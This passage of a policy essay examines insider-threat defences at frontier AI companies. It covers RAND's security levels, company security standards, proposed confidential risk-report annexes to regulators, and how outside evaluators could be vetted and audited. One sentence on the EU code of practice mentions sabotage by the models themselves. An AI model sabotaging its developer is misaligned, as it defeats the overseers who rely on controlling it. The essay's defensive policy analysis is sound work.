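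Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure its employees. The company says it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Hiring experienced people is sensible, but outsiders can't tell from these statements how well the defences work.

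RAND's 2024 study provides a yardstick. It describes five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each matched to one of its categories of attacker.

| Level | Meant to stop | What it includes for insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers | Security training, but the level does not cover insider threats |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Several people's approval for sensitive access; an insider-threat programme; a way to report risks |
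| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A more advanced programme; occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

SL3 covers insiders, but stopping one who works for an intelligence service would require SL4 or SL5. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, and that SL5 would take at least five years and need government help.

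RAND's experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scale measures protection against the theft of weights, so a company could score well and still let one person close a serious alert alone. Personal protection appears only at SL5, which is odd because a government can threaten a reviewer's parents without a top-priority operation.

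In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated insiders" were outside the scope of ASL-3, its security standard for some of its more dangerous models, because stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written in August 2025, notes that Google DeepMind planned only security level 2 (SL2) for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google published a new version of its safety framework the next month, so this may be out of date.

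In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the U.S. government should treat the security of AI companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The economic argument for this is good. A company pays the full cost of protecting its staff from a foreign intelligence service, but much of the benefit goes to everyone else, so companies will probably spend too little.

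### Reports to regulators

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally, but the laws set no minimum standard for a developer's plan. The European Union's code of practice goes further by requiring developers that sign it to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by the models themselves.

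In April 2026 Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, proposed a common format for these reports. Developers would describe their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because a public account could help someone get around them. The annex would cover:

- how the developer vets people for high-risk jobs
- how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including access to versions with fewer safeguards
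- whether staff learn to recognise coercion and can confidentially report that someone is targeting them
- past security breaches and tests that simulate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service

The access counts would be especially useful because a regulator could use them to estimate *n* in the calculation for shared authority. A regulator could also ask for a number the proposal does not list, which is how many people can approve a release or close a serious alert alone.

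A low number of flagged employees is hard to interpret, because a company that looks less carefully will also flag fewer people. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a low number, together with thorough vetting and strong deterrence, counts as evidence of safety, but a regulator would also need to know how many cases the company examined and how it chose them.

Confidential reports would also put descriptions of several companies' weak points in one office. A foreign intelligence service might then find it easier to recruit one official than an employee at each company. The regulator should therefore apply the same measures to itself, starting with limits on who can read the complete set. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports don't replace safeguards and their value depends on whether regulators can assess them.

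### Who checks the outside evaluators?

Outside access to unreleased models is growing. By May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reviewing models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The June 2026 executive order called for a system in which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

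De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, reports that the White House planned to keep the framework's details secret, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing the outside organisations with approved access. Secrecy about how officials test a model may be reasonable, since a developer could otherwise prepare for the test, but the case for keeping the standards for vetting evaluators secret seems weaker. De Mooy points out that export-control agencies have long published their rules' thresholds while keeping their assessment methods classified.

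Developers, evaluation companies and the government could each vet evaluators, but each has a drawback. A developer could reject anyone likely to write a critical report. An evaluation company that vets its own staff may be too small to do it well, and it has a commercial interest in more testing. The security company Irregular, whose staff helped write *AI Security Priorities*, disclosed there that it could profit from several of the recommendations. The government has the best information about foreign intelligence services, but it may want a particular model released quickly.

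Dividing responsibility for evaluators among separate organizations would help. A public body could vet them under published standards, with a right of appeal, and the evaluation company could decide which of them to send. The developer could control what they can access inside its systems but have no say in who is chosen.

Even a well-vetted evaluator can be a recruit, so someone should check the findings as well. Evaluators could keep records of every test they ran, including those they left out of the report, and a different organisation could repeat a random sample. That organisation should choose the sample after the evaluators have submitted their results, so that a recruit can't know in advance which tests will be repeated.
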